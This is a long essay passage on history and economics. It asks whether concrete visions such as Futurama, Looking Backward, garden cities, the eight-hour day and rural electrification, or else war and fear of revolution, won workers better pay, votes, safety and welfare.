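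The contracts may also have helped workers less than their terms suggest, because a higher hourly wage was no help in weeks when a plant was shut. Bunk's *Detroit Autoworkers' Elusive Postwar Boom* disputes that car workers prospered after 1950, and points out that Chrysler's contract followed a 104-day strike that left nearly 100,000 people out of work.

### Sixteen minutes in 1960

GM offered the public a far more attractive future than it had offered its workers. Its Futurama exhibit opened with the New York World's Fair on 30 April 1939. Visitors sat in moving armchairs, each with a recorded guide, and looked down on a model of America in 1960. Rejeski's *Who Needs Futurists When You Have The World's Fair* lists 500,000 model buildings, more than a million trees and 50,000 cars, 10,000 of them moving.

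The designer, Norman Bel Geddes, filled this landscape with motorways that had separate lanes for different speeds and no crossings at ground level. Cars travelled at up to 100 miles an hour. In the cities, people walked on pavements raised above the traffic. The ride ended at a full-size version of a future street junction, and visitors left with an "I Have Seen the Future" badge.

In *Magic Motorways* (1940), Bel Geddes described queues more than a mile long for the sixteen-minute Futurama ride. More than 5 million people saw the exhibit in its first season, equal to nearly 4 percent of the country's population. In May 1939 Gallup found it was the fair's most popular exhibit.

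Peter Norton, a historian of technology at the University of Virginia, sees Futurama as the high point of a sales campaign. In the 1920s, carmakers feared they were running out of customers, especially in cities, where streets were crowded and people blamed drivers for killing pedestrians. Norton argues in *Autonorama* (2021) that car companies and their allies needed people to put up with bad traffic while they waited for better roads. "The promise of future perfection can buy tolerance of present affliction," he writes. In his account, the exhibit helped people accept cities where driving was the only practical way to get around.

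He also objects to the badge, and told The Overhead Wire's *The Traffic War is Never Won* that GM was selling one specific future and implicitly excluding people from choosing their own. On the Media's *The Self-Driving Car Sales Pitch* replayed a recording in which visitors heard that city motorways would "displace outmoded business sections and undesirable slum areas whenever possible", though the people who lived in those areas had not agreed to this.

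But Norton doesn't reject visions. He said in Streetsblog NYC's *Peter Norton* (2014) that Futurama was probably the most amazing story anyone had told to change how people thought about cities, and he praised campaigners for showing that life without a car could be attractive.

### Did the ride build the roads?

According to Gallup's account, President Franklin Roosevelt asked Bel Geddes to advise on transport because the Futurama exhibit was so popular, and this led to the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1944. Most evidence suggests that government planning was well under way by then.

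Roosevelt dictated routes for a national network of toll motorways in December 1934. Mertz's *Origins of the Interstate* counts at least a dozen bills and resolutions on such roads in Congress between 1936 and early 1938, some of which cited Germany's new autobahns. Weingroff's *A Moment in Time* describes how Roosevelt gave the head of the Bureau of Public Roads a map with three east–west routes and five north–south ones on 2 February 1938 and asked for a study. Congress then ordered its own study. CityLab's *Like It or Not, Most Urban Freeways Are Here to Stay* (2014) dates the resulting report to 27 April 1939, three days before the fair opened.

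That report found that tolls would not pay for most of the network and recommended free motorways instead. After another official study, the 1944 act required officials to designate 40,000 miles of interstate highway. By 1947 they had chosen most of the routes, but Congress hadn't agreed on how to pay for the roads. The House rejected a bill in 1955 after trucking, oil and tyre companies fought its taxes. In 1956 Congress passed a plan in which fuel taxes went into a special fund and the federal government paid 90 percent of the cost.

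Futurama therefore can't have started the project, and the funding came 17 years after the exhibit. It may still have made the roads more popular. The Federal Highway Administration's *FHWA By Day* says it helped create public support, though in 1939 Business Week had reported that the roads bureau was "inclined to pooh-pooh the plan". Nobody seems to have measured visitors' support before and after the ride, and many visitors already owned cars and hated traffic jams.

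Norton's broader claim about car dependence is harder to test, because rising incomes, cheap petrol and government-backed mortgages for suburban houses also encouraged driving. By his own account, besides staging exhibits, the industry backed petrol taxes on condition that the money went to roads, and it campaigned for city rules against jaywalking. Futurama had an organised lobby behind it, which makes it a poor example of what a vision can achieve by itself.

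### The car as the cause of death

Bel Geddes also said that Futurama's motorways would make collisions impossible, and that "Automobiles are in no way responsible for our traffic problem." He was partly right about the roads, since interstates have far fewer deaths per mile than other American roads, but his claim about cars excused their makers too easily.

In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, accused carmakers of neglecting safety. In the best-known chapter, he wrote that the suspension of GM's Chevrolet Corvair made drivers lose control. Other chapters described hard dashboards and steering columns that speared drivers in crashes. Nader claimed that yearly styling changes added about $700 to the price of a car, while the industry spent 23 cents per car on safety research. Engineers already knew how to make cars safer, and Ford had advertised padded dashboards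 and seat belts in 1956, but the industry decided that safety did not sell.

GM hired private detectives to investigate Nader, as it had once done with union organisers. When this came out, the company's president apologised at a televised Senate hearing in March 1966. That September President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the government set safety standards for new cars and made companies tell owners about defects. Standards for seat belts, padding and collapsible steering columns took effect in 1968. Nader's book was mainly an accusation, but it also described specific safer designs that officials could require.

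Federal statistics show how many people have died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven:

| Year | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 1921 | 24.1 |
| 1937 | 14.0 |
| 1950 | 7.2 |
| 1960 | 5.1 |
| 1966 | 5.5 |
| 1980 | 3.3 |
| 2000 | 1.5 |
| 2014 | 1.1 |
| 2021 | 1.4 |

Norton calls 1937 the worst year for deaths per mile, but the rate was much higher in the early 1920s. It fell by a little over 3 percent a year between 1921 and 1966 and by about the same between 1966 and 2014, so these averages show no change in the trend after the 1966 law.

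The economist Sam Peltzman went further in 1975, arguing that the standards had not reduced total road deaths. He thought that drivers who felt safer took more risks, and that the additional pedestrian deaths cancelled out the gains for people inside cars. In 1984 Robert Crandall and John Graham found some sign of riskier driving, but concluded that the equipment's protection far outweighed it.

In 2015 Charles Kahane estimated for the federal safety agency that vehicle safety technology had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. The total includes equipment that companies fitted before the government required it, so it overstates the effect of the 1966 law alone. The benefit of seat belts also depended on people wearing them. Only about 14 percent of Americans did so in the early 1980s, before states began to require it, compared with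 around 90 percent in recent years.

The law probably saved a great many lives, since the equipment works and the death rate had been rising in the years before. But better roads, better emergency care, and campaigns against drunk driving also contributed, and the long-run trend doesn't show how much each one did.

### Dividing the credit

Cheap cars came closest to being achieved by a vision alone. Ford wanted to make them, millions of people wanted to buy them, and nobody had to force him to cut the price. But he also grew very rich by selling them, so this case is little evidence that a vision alone can produce benefits that an owner would have to pay for.

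The five-dollar day began in a similar way, but workers could lose what Ford had chosen to give. In October 1913, for example, Ford ended foremen's power to fire workers at will, but by the 1930s his security chief was firing union members, and the earlier reform gave workers no way to stop him. The union contract gave workers rights they could enforce, along with pensions, which Ford's vision had never included.

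Highways and safer cars needed both a design and the power to carry it out. Planners had mapped the highway routes years before Congress agreed on a tax to pay for them, and engineers had designed safer steering columns before a law required them in every new car.

People without power did badly even when a vision came true. Federal highway building displaced more than a million people, many of them from poor and Black neighbourhoods like those Futurama's narrator had called slums. Residents of San Francisco, Boston and other cities organised and stopped some of the planned roads. Congress agreed to pay for the roads in 1956, but it did not require help with moving costs and new housing for people displaced by federal projects until 1970.

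## Reform movements that began with a picture of a better society

Reform movements are a better test than Ford and General Motors of Alphane Moon's doubt that a positive agenda has ever made a difference by itself. The companies had money to build much of the future they advertised, while reformers often start with only a description. Four reform movements began with unusually clear pictures: a Boston without poverty, a town that owned its land, a working day of eight hours, and a farmhouse with electric light.

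### Boston in the year 2000

In January 1888 Edward Bellamy, a journalist from Massachusetts, published a novel called *Looking Backward*. Its hero, a rich Bostonian named Julian West, falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000. The nation now owns all industry and employs everyone. People study until they are 21, work until they are 45 and then retire, and each gets an equal share of what the country produces. When it rains, canopies roll out over the pavements, because people think it silly for everyone to carry an umbrella.

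In the novel, West's host explains that companies kept merging until a few giants ran the economy, and then the people took over the business themselves, without violence. He says society only had to "recognize and cooperate with that evolution".

The book eventually sold more than a million copies. In nineteenth-century America, only the anti-slavery novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* sold more in its first years. Readers in Boston started a club in 1888 to promote Bellamy's plan, which he called Nationalism because the nation would own industry. By 1891 there were about 160 clubs, 65 of them in California. Most members were professionals such as doctors, teachers and clergymen, and the movement at first stayed out of politics. In an 1892 article, *The Progress of Nationalism in the United States*, Bellamy boasted that perhaps no reform movement had ever got along with less management.

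The clubs did win a Massachusetts law that let towns run their own gas and electricity works. Nationalists around Boston first petitioned for it in 1889, and the bill passed the lower house but failed in the senate. They tried again with 13,000 signatures and the support of labour organisations, and the bill became law in 1891 despite opposition from gas and electric companies with $35 million of capital. According to the Town of Concord's *1891*, a page of local history, two town meetings in a row had to approve a scheme by two-thirds. Bellamy counted 16 Massachusetts towns and cities that had taken steps towards public lighting within a year.

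The movement then faded quickly. Hundreds of members left for the People's Party (the Populists), which had a real chance of winning elections. Bellamy's weekly paper never had more than about 8,000 subscribers and closed in 1894. By 1896 nearly all the clubs had gone.

The People's Party won 8.5 percent of the presidential vote in 1892, and nearly 1,500 of its candidates won office, according to Edward Bellamy House's *Talking Politics* (2022). Some of its leaders admired Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward*. Farm newspapers offered it with subscriptions, and Lorenzo Lewelling, the Populist governor of Kansas, called himself a Nationalist, the name Bellamy's followers used. McHugh argues in *Midwestern Populist Leadership and Edward Bellamy* that these leaders understood their grievances but "formulated no positive vision of America's future", and that Bellamy supplied one. The Populists'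 best-known novel, Ignatius Donnelly's *Caesar's Column*, ends with the collapse of civilisation.

Farmers had already organised against debt, freight rates and low crop prices before *Looking Backward* came out, so they didn't need Bellamy's vision to begin. Their movement still gives advocates of a positive vision a very strong example of a movement that wanted one. McHugh documents Bellamy's influence on its leaders without claiming that he caused the movement.

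Many of Bellamy's proposals were also old. *Nationalism*, an American Journal of Politics article that a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in 1892, observed that city ownership of waterworks had been common in America for 25 years, although no organised body had campaigned for the whole programme before his book appeared. Bellamy thought a book of propaganda worked by saying what everyone was about to say, and wrote that one could almost argue that "in proportion as a book is effective it is unnecessary."

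The evidence that the novel changed particular people is stronger. Places Journal's *The Splendor of Our Public and Common Life* describes how Sylvester Baxter, a founder of the first club, made the political case for Boston's metropolitan parks in the 1890s. Emil Seidel, who became the socialist mayor of Milwaukee in 1910, wrote that the novel "finally tossed me headlong into the cause of Socialism". People may give one memorable book too much credit for a change of mind that had many causes. Still, the novel seems to have drawn in some reformers who were useful long after the clubs had closed.

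### The town that would own its land

Another convert was Ebenezer Howard, an English shorthand writer who helped get *Looking Backward* published in Britain. Howard liked the cooperation Bellamy described but not the centralised economy, and he wanted to start with a single town.

Ebenezer Howard set out his plan in *To-Morrow: A Peaceful Path to Real Reform* (1898). Its most famous diagram shows people between three magnets. The first is the town, which has jobs and company but also slums and high rents. The second is the country, which has fresh air but low wages and little to do. The third is a "garden city" that combines the advantages of both. Other diagrams show a circular town of 30,000 people surrounded by farms, with a garden in the middle, a glass shopping arcade, a tree-lined avenue 420 feet wide, and factories beside a railway at the edge.

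Howard also worked out how to pay for the town. Trustees would borrow £240,000 at 4 percent to buy 6,000 acres of farmland at £40 an acre. The yearly interest of £9,600 would come to 6 shillings for each of the 32,000 residents of the town and its farms. If each resident paid £2 a year, the trustees would collect £64,000, enough to cover the interest, put £4,400 towards repaying the loan and spend £50,000 on roads, schools and other public works. Howard estimated that people in England and Wales were paying an average of £4 10s a year in ground rent and local taxes.

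The plan depended on owning the land in common. Farmland becomes far more valuable when 30,000 people move onto it, and normally the landlord collects the gain. In Howard's town the trustees would collect it for the residents, and once they had repaid the loan they could spend the surplus on things like old-age pensions.

The first attempt began in 1903 at Letchworth, north of London. O'Sullivan's *Letchworth* recounts that Howard's more businesslike allies doubted they could raise money for a town run by trustees and an elected council. They set up a company instead and limited its dividends to 5 percent. By the official opening it had raised £40,000, less than half the starting capital it wanted. The company could not afford to build houses, so settlers needed enough capital to build their own, which at first kept working-class families out.

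The residents also weakened the plan. They could choose a lease that let the company revise the rent after ten years or one that fixed the rent for 99 years, and almost all of them chose the fixed rent. This made sense for each household, but it meant the town gained little as its land became more valuable.

Letchworth eventually paid its way. *Housing on a Sound Financial Basis*, a 1929 letter to The Spectator, reported that shareholders had gone many years without a dividend but were now getting the full 5 percent, with a surplus left over. Common ownership was harder to keep. The company dropped its dividend limit in 1949, and an outside firm later bought control. Letchworth Garden City's *Our History* records that Parliament transferred the estate to a public corporation in 1962. Five years later a national law gave leaseholders the right to buy their land. A charity now owns what is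 left of the estate and, according to O'Sullivan, spends about £4 million a year on local projects. Letchworth had 33,990 residents in 2021, close to the 32,000 Howard planned for, but many of them own the land under their homes.

Frederic Osborn, who had worked in Letchworth, had decided by 1918 that new towns would need the government's help. Parliament provided it in the New Towns Act of 1946, which let ministers choose a site and appoint a development corporation. The corporation could force landowners to sell and borrow from the Treasury. The first new town was Stevenage, a few miles from Letchworth, where residents booed the minister responsible. More than two million people now live in Britain's new towns.

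The layout of these towns drew a good deal on Howard's diagrams, which had separate industrial areas and plentiful green space, but their financing drew much less on his ideas. The development corporations owned the land on behalf of the state, not the residents, and governments later sold much of it. The act gave Howard's followers the money and legal powers that Letchworth had lacked, but ministers kept most control.

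### Eight hours for what we will

The eight-hour movement had a much shorter vision, summed up in a slogan usually credited to Robert Owen, the Welsh factory owner and socialist: eight hours' labour, eight hours' recreation, eight hours' rest. American workers later sang about "eight hours for what we will". Supporters didn't have to agree on how people should spend their free time, and any worker with a clock could check whether an employer kept to eight hours.

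On 21 April 1856, stonemasons building the University of Melbourne stopped work and marched to Parliament House. They wanted an eight-hour day at the pay they had been getting for ten hours. Two of their leaders, James Stephens and James Galloway, had been Chartists, members of a British movement to win working men the vote. The employers agreed. The gold rush had left builders short of skilled workers, which made a strike very expensive. Many workers in shops and clothing workshops, who were easier to replace, waited decades for the same hours.

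In the United States, the machinist Ira Steward argued in the 1860s that shorter hours would raise wages, because people with more leisure would want more things and insist on being paid enough to buy them. Eight-hour leagues spread through the cities, and some states passed eight-hour laws, but employers easily evaded them. Many of the leagues collapsed in the 1870s.

In 1884 a federation of unions announced that from 1 May 1886 eight hours would be a full day's work. The date gave workers a reason to expect that others would stop work when they did, which a slogan alone could not do. More than 300,000 people took part, and many won shorter hours. On 4 May someone threw a bomb at police during a labour rally in Haymarket Square, Chicago. A court convicted eight anarchists without establishing who had thrown it, and the state hanged four of them. Public opinion turned against the unions,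 and many employers soon went back to longer days.

The eight-hour day became standard in stages. Coal miners in several American states won it by contract in 1898. Congress gave it to railroad workers in 1916 to prevent a national strike, and France made it law in 1919. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 required many American employers to pay overtime after 44 hours a week, a threshold that fell to 40 in 1940. In Australia, an arbitration court made 40 hours the standard week from 1948.

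Better machines helped shorten the working day, because a factory that produces more per hour can close earlier without producing less. Ford introduced the eight-hour day in 1914 without a strike. But higher output did not shorten the day automatically, since output rose throughout the nineteenth century while many people still worked ten hours or more. The eight-hour slogan gave workers a specific demand, and they usually won it when labour was scarce or a strike would hurt their employers.

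### Light on the farm

Writers had imagined grander uses for electricity than lighting a barn. An essay by Nesta, a British research foundation, describes Émile Zola's 1901 novel *Travail*, in which electric power transforms an industrial town and becomes as free as air. The anarchist Peter Kropotkin hoped electricity would let people leave large factories, as some comb-makers in the French town of Oyonnax had left their workshops to work at home. American farmers mostly wanted lights, an iron and a pump so they wouldn't have to carry water.

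In 1935 about one American farm in ten had electricity from a power line, compared with around nine in ten city homes. Power companies said lines could cost $2,000 a mile and farmers would not use enough electricity to pay for them. Morris Cooke, an engineer, had helped draw up a plan for rural power in Pennsylvania in the 1920s, but the state legislature rejected it.

President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935 and put Cooke in charge. Cooke first offered cheap loans to the power companies. They proposed to take almost all of the $100 million available, while insisting that few farms that seriously needed electricity still lacked it. Cooke turned to cooperatives, which farmers would own and run. The Rural Electrification Act of 1936 provided long-term federal loans.

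Farmers had to go from door to door, persuade neighbours to pay a joining fee, typically $5, and find enough customers along each mile of road to repay the loan. Interested farmers could respond to a March 1936 notice in Hampton, Iowa, by sending in a card with their farm's location and, if possible, the names of interested neighbours. The agency also sent out a travelling show to demonstrate electric cookers and farm machines, so people could see the future they were signing up for.

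Electric cooperatives also had less of a free-rider problem than most campaigns do. A mason who stayed at work might still get the eight-hour day that others had won, but a farm household that didn't join the cooperative went without electricity.

Some power companies fought the cooperatives by refusing to sell them electricity at a reasonable price. Others hurriedly built what farmers called "spite lines" to the most profitable customers, hoping that the remaining farms would be too scattered to support a cooperative. Federal loans let the farmers build their own lines anyway, and standard designs brought the cost below $1,000 a mile.

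About a third of American farms had electricity by 1941, and more than 90 percent did by the mid-1950s. The cooperatives were not the only cause. Farm incomes recovered in the 1940s, and private companies connected many farms themselves, partly to keep the cooperatives out. But the companies had had decades to connect farms before they faced any competition.

### What each picture needed

| Vision | What supporters could do | Who provided the money or gave way | What came of it |
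|---|---|---|---|
| A nationalised economy | Join a club, sign a petition | Massachusetts legislators | Some publicly owned utilities, and recruits for later reforms |
| Garden cities | Buy shares, move to Letchworth | Private investors, then the Treasury | Greener new towns, but little common ownership |
| The eight-hour day | Join a union, stop work together | Employers facing strikes, then legislatures and courts | Most of it, after many decades |
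| Electricity on farms | Sign up neighbours, run a cooperative | The federal government | Nearly all of it, within about 20 years |

Three of these movements kept much the same vision while their resources changed. Massachusetts legislators rejected the lighting bill but passed it once the unions and more petitioners supported it. Howard's company struggled to start one town, and his followers got many more when the Treasury was willing to lend. Cooke's ideas failed in Pennsylvania but succeeded with federal money. In each case the vision alone wasn't enough, as Alphane Moon suggested.

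This doesn't mean the visions were unnecessary. Power companies had money in the 1920s but spent it in the cities, and builders spent theirs on ordinary suburbs. Cooke and Howard described projects that people with money weren't already planning, which gave governments something to fund once they were willing. Alphane Moon's claim is wrong if it means that visions made no difference to what people built.

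More detail did not make a vision more successful. Bellamy's was by far the most complete, down to the canopies, but less of it came true than of the others. It also left readers with little to do, since he presented history as already heading that way. The masons and farmers had tasks that obviously mattered to the result, which probably strengthened their participative efficacy. They could also win in one city or county without waiting for the whole country to change.

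But these four movements are famous because they achieved something, so they make visions look more effective than they usually are. Scholars have counted more than 150 sequels and other fictional replies to *Looking Backward*, and hardly any are remembered for starting a movement.

Charles Fourier's vision is a better-known failure. He wanted about 1,600 people to live and work together in a large building called a phalanstery, choosing jobs to suit their passions and changing them often. Marx and Engels criticised him as a utopian. Horace Greeley, a leading New York newspaper editor, promoted Fourier's plan in the 1840s, and Americans founded about 30 communities based on it. Brook Farm, near Boston, adopted the plan in 1844 and began building a phalanstery, which burned down before anyone moved in. The community broke up the year after the fire. Nearly all the others closed within a few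 years, and no government or large employer took up the plan.

Fourier's followers had a concrete picture of a better society, famous admirers, some money and plenty to do. They may have failed because they asked people to give up their homes and savings, while a farmer risked only $5. Bellamy instead blamed the struggle over slavery for drawing away their best supporters. With so few well-documented failures to compare, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

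## Whether it took wars and revolutions to share the gains

British wages are a good test of Alphane Moon's claim that wars and revolutionary regimes brought industrial society into balance, because Britain industrialised first and without a revolution. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, or what pay could buy, rose by only 12 percent. He named this lag after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

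Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, thinks the lag was smaller. He estimates that output per worker grew by about 38 percent between 1780 and 1840, and real wages by 18 percent. Other historians have estimated that wages rose by 35 or 46.5 percent, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer their data.

Allen and Crafts also disagree about who got the gains. Allen calculates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits more than doubled. Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, and that profits grew at the expense of landlords. Part of the difference comes from prices. Cotton cloth became much cheaper, but workers spent much of their pay on food, so a mill could pay out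 the same share of its revenue in wages even though its workers couldn't buy much more bread. Crafts therefore warns economists against treating the period as a precedent for AI shrinking labour's share.

Allen attributes the end of the lag to investment rather than revolt. In his model, new machines made capital more valuable and raised profits, and owners invested part of those profits in more equipment. By the middle of the century, investment had caught up with what the new technology required, and wages began to rise with output. Other economists blame the lag on bad harvests, the wars against Napoleon and the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive until 1846. On that view, war delayed workers' gains. Allen's model fits the timing well, though that doesn't prove politics had no effect. But British real wages had more than doubled before either world war or the Russian Revolution, so those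 events can't have caused that rise.

### Why a frightened ruler might offer the vote

Fear of revolution may have done more to win people the vote and pensions than to raise their wages. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich people who controlled governments let poor people vote because they feared a revolution. They knew the poor would probably vote for higher taxes, but a promise to share their wealth later would not have been believable.

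In an invented country, each of 20 years is either tense or calm, and the first is tense. A revolt would succeed only in a tense year, and each poor household would then be £8 a year better off, after allowing for the damage. The ruler can afford to pay each household £10 a year, and if poor people had the vote, they would vote themselves that full amount every year. The table shows what a household can expect over the 20 years, depending on how often later years are tense.

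| What happens | One later year in ten is tense | Nine later years in ten are tense |
|---|---|---|
| The household joins a successful revolt now | £160 | £160 |
| The ruler pays £10 in tense years only | £29 | £181 |
| The household gets the vote | £200 | £200 |

In the first column, the household gets £10 now and can expect another £19 over the remaining 19 years, which is much less than it would gain from a revolt. The ruler could promise to pay in calm years too, but would have no reason to keep the promise once the danger of revolt had passed. Giving the household the vote solves this problem if the vote is hard to take back, because voters can then set the taxes themselves.

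In the second column, the threat of revolt returns so often that people gain more from the payments than from revolting, and the ruler can keep power by paying. A constant threat may therefore lead to welfare payments instead of a wider right to vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state without becoming a real democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

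The ruler could also send in troops. Acemoglu and Robinson left this option out, but *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) adds it to the theory. In the first column, the ruler should expect about 2.9 tense years, counting this one. If troops always win, repression is cheaper than extending the vote as long as each crackdown costs less than about £69 per poor household. The theory therefore predicts that rulers will extend the vote where revolt is a real but infrequent danger and crushing it would be expensive.

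Acemoglu and Robinson assume that rebels can deny the gains to people who did not join the revolt, which removes the free-rider problem. Real rebels can seldom do this. For example, a new government that abolishes a tax usually abolishes it for everyone.

Some of the history fits the theory well. In November 1830, a few days after becoming British prime minister, Earl Grey told the House of Lords that his principle was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". But Acemoglu and Robinson don't think fear of revolution explains every extension of the vote. They think British women gained the vote in 1918 and 1928 because social values changed, since campaigners for women's suffrage could not have started a revolution.

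### Burning haystacks and a one-vote majority

Before Grey's bill to reform Parliament became the Reform Act of 1832, farm labourers across southern and eastern England smashed threshing machines and burned farm buildings in the Swing riots. Most of the riots happened between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second election was in effect a referendum on the bill. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, used this timing to test whether fear had changed votes.

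They mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Allowing for earlier results and local conditions, they found that each additional riot nearby raised the share of seats won by supporters of reform, mostly Whigs, by about half a percentage point. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which suggests that they hadn't simply broken out in places that already favoured reform.

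Reformers' average share of the seats rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Aidt and Franck credit the riots with about half of this rise. However, they estimate that the riots alone would have raised the share to 48.1 percent, which is closer to two-fifths of the rise. Their other methods gave effects large enough to explain all of it.

Fear seems to have mattered less in Parliament. In March 1831, before that election, the bill had survived a vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, compared members' votes with events in their constituencies. Petitions and peaceful meetings had more influence than violence. Riots in towns had some effect, but those in the countryside had none. Most members did not live in their constituencies, which may be why the Swing riots frightened voters more than the members.

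The rioters frightened the voters, but they wanted work and better pay, and there is little sign that they were campaigning to reform Parliament. The Whig leaders had wanted a limited reform for years. The act only raised the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent. The labourers did not get the vote, so their violence mainly helped people richer than themselves.

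### Revolutions in other countries

Aidt and Jensen tested the theory across Europe between 1820 and 1938. They measured fear of revolution by counting revolutionary events elsewhere on the continent, because these did not depend on a country's own politics. Each additional event was associated with a rise of about 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 percent higher odds of a major voting reform.

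Aidt and Jensen allowed for other influences, such as income, education and war, and found some evidence that war also led to voting reform. But besides frightening the rich, a foreign revolution can show campaigners that change is possible and give them demands to copy. Their theory includes both effects, but their results can't separate them.

Norway after the First World War shows in more detail what governments feared. The country had been neutral, so its reforms did not reward soldiers for fighting. In 1919 its Labour Party joined the Comintern, the international organisation of communist parties that the Bolsheviks had founded in Moscow. For *Reforming to Survive* (2022), Rasmussen and Knutsen searched Norwegian archives to find out how employers and politicians reacted.

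The Norwegian parliament rejected an eight-hour day in 1909 and 1915 but passed one in 1919. *Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, Rasmussen and Knutsen's summary of the book, reports that the head of the main employers' federation admitted his members would once have fought the demand with every means they had. Fredrik Stang, a leading Conservative, thought the country had to choose between electoral reform and a civil war followed by a workers' dictatorship. Also in 1919, parliament changed the voting system so that socialists would win a fairer share of the seats.

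The fear had faded by about 1923. Workers kept the reforms that had already taken effect, but politicians dropped those they had only promised. Norway passed a pension law in 1923 but never put it into force, and old people waited until 1936 for a new one. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's point that a promise is unreliable once the danger that prompted it has passed.

Rasmussen and Knutsen then compared countries around the world. In January 1919, Leon Trotsky had invited radical groups from some of these countries to help found the Comintern, and the researchers treated an invitation as a sign that a country's rulers had reason to fear revolution. Countries with invited groups later cut working hours by more than other countries and made welfare programmes more generous, even after allowing for their experience of war and the strength of their moderate socialists. They still had shorter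 working hours at the end of the Cold War. Trotsky didn't choose the groups at random, so other differences between the countries may explain part of the result. Together with the Norwegian records, though, this is the best evidence that fear of revolution improved conditions for workers.

### What war did

The Stanford historian Walter Scheidel made the broadest case that large falls in inequality have required violence. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), he argued that only four things have greatly reduced inequality: mass mobilisation for war, revolutions that transform society, the collapse of states, and deadly plagues. In Japan, for instance, the richest 1 percent's share of all income fell from about 20 percent in 1938 to about 6 percent in 1945.

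But less inequality doesn't always mean poor people are better off. The war ruined many rich Japanese, and in 1945 much of the population was going hungry. In Britain, real wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900, although the richest 1 percent still owned roughly two-thirds of the country's wealth just before the First World War. British income inequality may also have fallen sharply in peacetime. Acemoglu and Robinson cite estimates that put it at 0.627 in 1871 and 0.443 in 1901, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all the income). They admit that nineteenth-century figures like these are not very reliable.

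The evidence that war mattered is stronger for taxes. In Stanford News Service's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, the political scientist Kenneth Scheve explains that no country's top rate of income tax passed 10 percent before 1914. Countries that raised mass armies then increased their top rates sharply. The United States went from 7 percent in 1913 to 77 percent in 1918. Scheve and David Stasavage also tested other explanations, including democracy, inequality and the government's capacity to collect taxes. According to the Cato Institute's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of their book, they found that only mass mobilisation pushed top rates above 50 percent.

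Scheve and Stasavage explain this as a matter of fairness. Governments conscripted ordinary men while some rich people stayed at home and profited from war contracts. Campaigners could argue that a state conscripting men should also conscript wealth. Governments needed millions of people to fight and make weapons, so they had good reason to listen even if they did not expect a revolution. Scheve told Stanford News that he does not expect such high tax rates to return, because drones and professional soldiers have made mass armies less useful.

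High taxes on the rich first paid for weapons and were not the main source of funding for the later welfare states. The economic historian Peter Lindert found in *Growing Public* (2004) that countries with generous social spending relied heavily on broad taxes, such as consumption taxes. War may therefore explain the highest tax rates but not most of what workers gained.

### Laws without a war or a revolution

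Governments passed several important laws to protect workers and poor people well before 1914.

| Law | What people got | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|
| British Factory Act, 1833 | Most textile mills could no longer employ children under nine. Older children got shorter hours, and four inspectors enforced the rules. | Workers' committees and religious and Tory campaigners |
| British Ten Hours Act, 1847 | A ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills | Much the same alliance |
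| German social insurance, 1883 to 1889 | Sick pay, accident insurance, and pensions from the age of 70 | The government, which feared the socialists |
| New Zealand pensions, 1898 | Up to £18 a year for poor people aged 65 or over whom officials considered respectable | A Liberal government and its voters |
| British reforms, 1906 to 1911 | School meals, pensions of up to 5 shillings a week from the age of 70, and health and unemployment insurance | Liberals, trade unions and the new Labour Party |

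The German laws were passed peacefully, but they were clearly a response to the threat of socialism. In 1878 Otto von Bismarck's government persuaded parliament to ban socialist organisations, meetings and newspapers. Social insurance was meant to win over the workers the ban had antagonised. That failed, as the socialists' share of the vote doubled from about 10 percent in 1887 to about 20 percent in 1890. But the insurance remained in place after the ban lapsed.

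Fear is a weaker explanation for the British factory acts. In 1830 Richard Oastler, who managed a landowner's estate in Yorkshire, compared child labour in the mills with slavery, and workers set up committees to demand a ten-hour day. Strikes and huge Chartist meetings alarmed the government in the years before the 1847 act. But by the time it passed, a slump had already shortened hours in many mills, which made it harder for owners to argue that a ten-hour day would ruin them. Many landowners were also angry with the manufacturers for getting the Corn Laws repealed, which helped the workers. Aidt and Franck count the 1833 act among the reforms that suited the existing elite.

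New Zealand is the clearest exception to the claim that only violence or fear made the rich share. Employers had defeated a large maritime strike in 1890, and there was no serious prospect of revolution. But all men could vote from 1879 and all women from 1893, and the Liberals, who introduced an old-age pension, needed their support. The pension was far from universal; for example, it excluded Chinese residents.

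Britain's Liberals also had to worry about elections, since Labour had won 29 seats in 1906. In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget that taxed the rich more heavily to pay for pensions and warships, and passed it only after the Liberals had held on to power in another election. The Boer War of 1899 to 1902 had some influence, because the army had turned away many unfit recruits. Germany's fear of socialism also influenced Britain indirectly, because David Lloyd George, the finance minister, went to Germany in 1908 to study its insurance system.

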